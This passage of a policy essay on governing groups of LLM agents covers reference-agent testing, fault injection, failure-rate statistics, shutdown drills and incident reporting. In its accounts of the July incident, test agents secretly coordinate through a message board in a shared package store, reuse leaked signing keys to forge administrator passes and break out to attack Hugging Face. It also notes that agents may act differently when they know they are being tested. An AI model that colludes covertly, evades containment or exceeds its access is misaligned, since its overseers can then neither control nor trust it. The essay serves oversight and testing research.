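*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". When companies keep their designs secret and can't test their agents together, a regulator could publish reference agents for each developer to test against. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that passing such a test is not enough.

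Their example uses points on a plane, but clocks illustrate the same idea. Suppose delivery robots are safe together only if their clocks differ by at most 10 seconds, and the reference robot's clock is exactly right. A robot that is 9 seconds fast and one that is 9 seconds slow both pass, but their clocks differ by 18 seconds, so they are not safe together. If the regulator adds a second reference robot that is 10 seconds fast, a robot passes only if it is between 0 and 10 seconds fast. Fewer robots pass, but any two that do are safe together.

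Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents that pass are all safe with one another only if the reference agents belong to exactly one maximal safe group, meaning a safe group that would become unsafe if any other agent joined. Nobody could establish that language-model agents meet this condition, because their behaviour depends on everything they have read.

Testing components separately can still be useful without a proof that they are safe together. UN Regulation 157 sets out traffic manoeuvres that an automated lane-keeping system must handle. Small power sources must pass tests under standard grid conditions before they connect to the grid. Li and colleagues call the power tests effective in practice, although the tests do not formally guarantee that the connected devices are safe together.

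#### From a small sandbox to real customers

An operator that controls all the agents can test the actual group. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends doing this in stages. The retailer might start with the orchestrator and three sub-agents in a sandbox, with invented customers and fake money. The agents need the models, instructions, tools and approval rules they will have in deployment, and an order database that changes as they act. The test should run for many rounds, because an agent may behave differently after an hour of messages.

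Testers add agents a few at a time and look for a size at which the group's behaviour changes suddenly. They also give a single agent the same work to see whether the group does better. They can also reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If the group then behaves differently, passing with one wording is little evidence that it would pass with another.

The next stage is to break things on purpose:

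| Injected fault | In the refund group | What the group should do |
|---|---|---|
| A missing member | The fraud-checking agent stops answering | Hold the refund and tell a person |
| A false result | An agent reports that goods came back when they did not | Catch the error before paying |
| A contradiction | The courier's record and the warehouse's record disagree | Ask for clarification |
| A hostile member | One agent tells the others that refunds no longer need approval | Refuse and report it |
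| An unplanned channel | A note from an unknown agent appears in shared storage | Leave it alone and report it |

Testers record whether the group contains each fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. The assessor should choose some of the faults and keep them secret until the test, because an operator that chose them all could pick only those its agents handle well.

The last stages use a realistic copy of the company's systems, then a pilot with real customers and small refunds. Reid and colleagues note that close supervision during a pilot can hide problems, since supervisors may prevent failures that would occur once they are gone. They also advise keeping the testers who attack the system independent of the development team, which has deadlines to meet.

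Injected faults are even more useful for the 30,000 isolated runs, because a test without them would probably miss the problem. On 8 July, agents at OpenAI started a message board twice. If two agents in every 30,000 would do this unprompted, a trial with 300 agents would have only a 2% chance of including one. The true rate may be higher, since an agent that finds a board doesn't need to start one, but a small trial would still usually pass.

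Suppose the testers plant a note themselves and 4% of agents would respond to it, the same share as if 1,200 of 30,000 agents joined a board. In a trial with 300 agents, about 12 should then respond, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 200,000. The trial agents need budgets as large as those in the real test, because the July agents with more room to reason were more likely to join.

#### What a pass is worth

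If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A retailer that runs its group of agents 1,000 times a day might then see ten failures a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The 2025 report suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences between the simulation and real use. This doesn't work when the simulation produces no failures, because any factor times zero is zero. The retailer should instead apply the factor to the upper limit on the failure rate. With a factor of 5, the limit of 1% becomes 5%.

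Testing costs rise quickly when faults can combine. Suppose each of the 21 agents can have five kinds of fault, and testers repeat every case 30 times at $5 a run. Testing each fault alone takes 3,150 runs and costs $15,750. Testing every pair of faults in different agents takes 157,500 runs and costs $787,500.

Even an expensive test shows only how the group behaved on that day, and agents may behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Rewording an instruction or adding a tool can in effect create a different agent, and agents adapt to one another as they work. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new model or a much larger group.

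Critics can fairly object that a standard would set rules before the science is ready. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) review more than 80 comments sent to NIST and find that most commenters want it to extend existing frameworks, not build a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that a voluntary standard can become the benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. Firms would then have to follow it in practice, even if it favoured one company's design.

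A standard can reduce this risk by specifying results instead of products. For example, a requirement that no unlisted channel carry a message between runs will probably stay useful longer than a requirement to use a particular kind of sandbox. Waiting is also risky, because existing drafts and frameworks leave gaps. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of five categories of threat from agents, of which the draft European standards substantively address only two. The other three include threats from the protocols that agents use with one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against the risks of agent groups, and the best framework covered 65.3% of them.

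### Stopping members and their successors

> The operator shall be able to stop every member of a group, and every agent a member has started, within a stated time. The operator shall also find and disable anything the group left behind that a later agent could use to continue the group's work.

Stopping agents one by one can fail if the others keep starting new ones. If a group has 1,000 agents and each starts a new agent every 20 minutes, the group adds about 50 agents a minute. Responders who stop 50 a minute would never shrink it. They should block new starts first, then revoke credentials and stop the members. Pausing agents instead of deleting them preserves their memory for investigators.

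For the refund group, Reid and colleagues recommend a recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator passes the stop signal to every sub-agent. A fixed lifespan then ends any sub-agent that misses the signal. The laboratory has no orchestrator, so it needs another way to choose which runs to stop. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run that set off an alert on 27 June.

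Shutting down a collective requires removing its files as well as ending every process. On 19 July, agents used leftover files that included a signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging administrator passes, all in a part of the package store that anyone could read.

An assessor can check the requirement with an unannounced drill. Before the drill starts, the assessor hides a sub-agent under another account, a stored key, and a script that will run the next morning. The operator passes if it finds all three within the stated time and new agents started the next day can't pick up the old work.

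A drill is weak evidence if the operator runs it while the agents are idle. During a real stop, the retailer may be partway through paying refunds, so it needs a rule for each kind of job. For refunds, the rule could be to finish payments already sent to the bank and start no others.

### Incident reports that describe the group

> When a collective is involved in an incident, the operator shall file one report on the group. The report shall state how many agents took part, as a range if necessary, which channels they used, how they joined and divided the work, what they left behind, whom they affected, and which records are missing.

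An operator can file an accurate report that doesn't mention that agents were working together. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's responders could have correctly reported only a crashed server, an unauthorised account and some malicious add-ons. The report form should therefore include a question about whether the agents influenced one another, with "no" and "not checked" as separate answers. An assessor can then compare a sample of closed reports with the logs and look for several reports that describe parts of the same group.

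Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. NIST and its partners partly filled this gap in October, when they published a definition of a control incident. Reid and colleagues report that public databases mostly record harms that are already public, so they miss problems that companies discover internally. A confidential reporting channel might collect more of these.

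A full reconstruction is too expensive to require for every near-miss. METR's analysis of the July transcripts used about $300 of computing credits per transcript. A sensible rule would require a short report with estimates within days, and a full one only if the harm or the risk was serious.

### Two cases and their costs

| Requirement | Refund group | 30,000 isolated runs |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | Clear from the design | Essential, because the design says there is no group |
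| List of channels | Short | Essential, and hard to complete |
| Limits on totals | Essential, and fairly cheap | Useful for storage, network traffic and new accounts |
| Group tests | Essential, and the largest cost | A few hundred agents with planted notes |
| Stopping the group | Easy, except for half-finished refunds | Essential, and expensive if the alarm is false |
| Reports on the group | Usually short | Very expensive if they require a full reconstruction |

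The retailer knows its agents and most of their channels, so its main worry is what they do together. If it changes models four times a year and repeats the single-fault tests each time, it will spend $63,000 a year at the prices above. A large retailer can afford this, but a shop with three agents probably can't. Wallsten and Oh Lam report a similar warning from ACT, a trade association for app developers, that guidance written for very large firms could lock out small ones. The requirements can allow for this by linking the amount of testing to the damage the group could do. If a reliable limit stops the shop's agents from refunding more than €200 a day, the shop can skip most tests.

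The laboratory is most worried about a group of agents it doesn't know exists. Giving every run its own copy of the package store would help, and might take little machine time. If each copy took 40 seconds, 30,000 runs would need about 333 hours of machine time, although engineers would need longer than that to build the system.

False alarms could cost the laboratory far more. If the average run has used $200 of computing when an alert arrives, ending all 30,000 runs could waste $6 million. Software that can pause and resume runs replaces most of this loss with a delay. Without it, on-call staff might have to decide within half an hour, with little evidence, whether to risk wasting $6 million. But letting the runs continue can be expensive too, since by outside estimates the computing for OpenAI's investigation also cost millions.

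### Whether ordinary controls are enough

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that attacks by agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It recommends familiar measures, such as giving each agent only the access it needs, isolating systems from one another, and using several independent layers of defence so that no single failure is fatal. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute argue that governance has to target the system of interacting agents, because groups can fail in ways that a single agent cannot.

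The two positions have much in common. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can combine weaknesses into an attack that assessing each weakness separately would miss. It also plans to expand its training and testing of interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend narrow permissions and repeated authorisation checks, and they think organisations can extend many existing practices to agents. The two positions also partly concern different problems. OpenAI's claim is about break-ins, whereas much of the Gradient Institute's report concerns failures without any break-in, such as agents that talk one another into a wrong answer. Least privilege and isolation do little to prevent such failures.

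It is still disputed whether group requirements would prevent anything that ordinary controls, applied well, would not when agents break out of a test. The July incident offers evidence for both sides. The agents relied on a shared credential, software flaws and a server they could write to, all of which are ordinary security problems. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

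OpenAI applied ordinary controls on 5 and 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the paths the agents had exploited, and restricted their requests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. METR explains that the agents could create the board's folders with the minimum permissions needed to install packages. Those permissions were not excessive by the usual standard of least privilege, but they still let the group communicate.

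Isolation is an ordinary control, and it would have worked if it had extended to the package store. But nobody would have known to isolate the store without asking what agents could pass to one another through it. For unplanned groups, the group requirements are probably most useful for showing operators where to put ordinary controls.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents become more capable. This supports changing how models behave at least as much as it supports regulating groups of agents.

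An experiment could help settle the dispute. A laboratory would run many batches of the same tasks with strong ordinary controls on every agent, varying the number of agents in a batch and whether they could leave one another messages. If the agents act independently, doubling their number should roughly double the serious breaches, and the breaches should be scattered across batches. If agents spread methods to one another, breaches should rise faster than the number of agents and cluster, with none in most batches and hundreds in a few. Impossible tasks can also produce clusters, so the comparison needs batches with the same tasks in which agents cannot leave messages.

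If breaches stayed rare and scattered even when agents could communicate, OpenAI's view of intrusions would look right. If breaches clustered only when agents could communicate, tests of individual runs would understate the danger of large batches, and the case for group requirements would be much stronger.

Incident reports could provide a second kind of evidence by showing how often a group of agents causes harm even when every ordinary control works as specified. Nobody can calculate that rate yet, because companies publish few of their incidents and have no common way to report whether the agents influenced one another.
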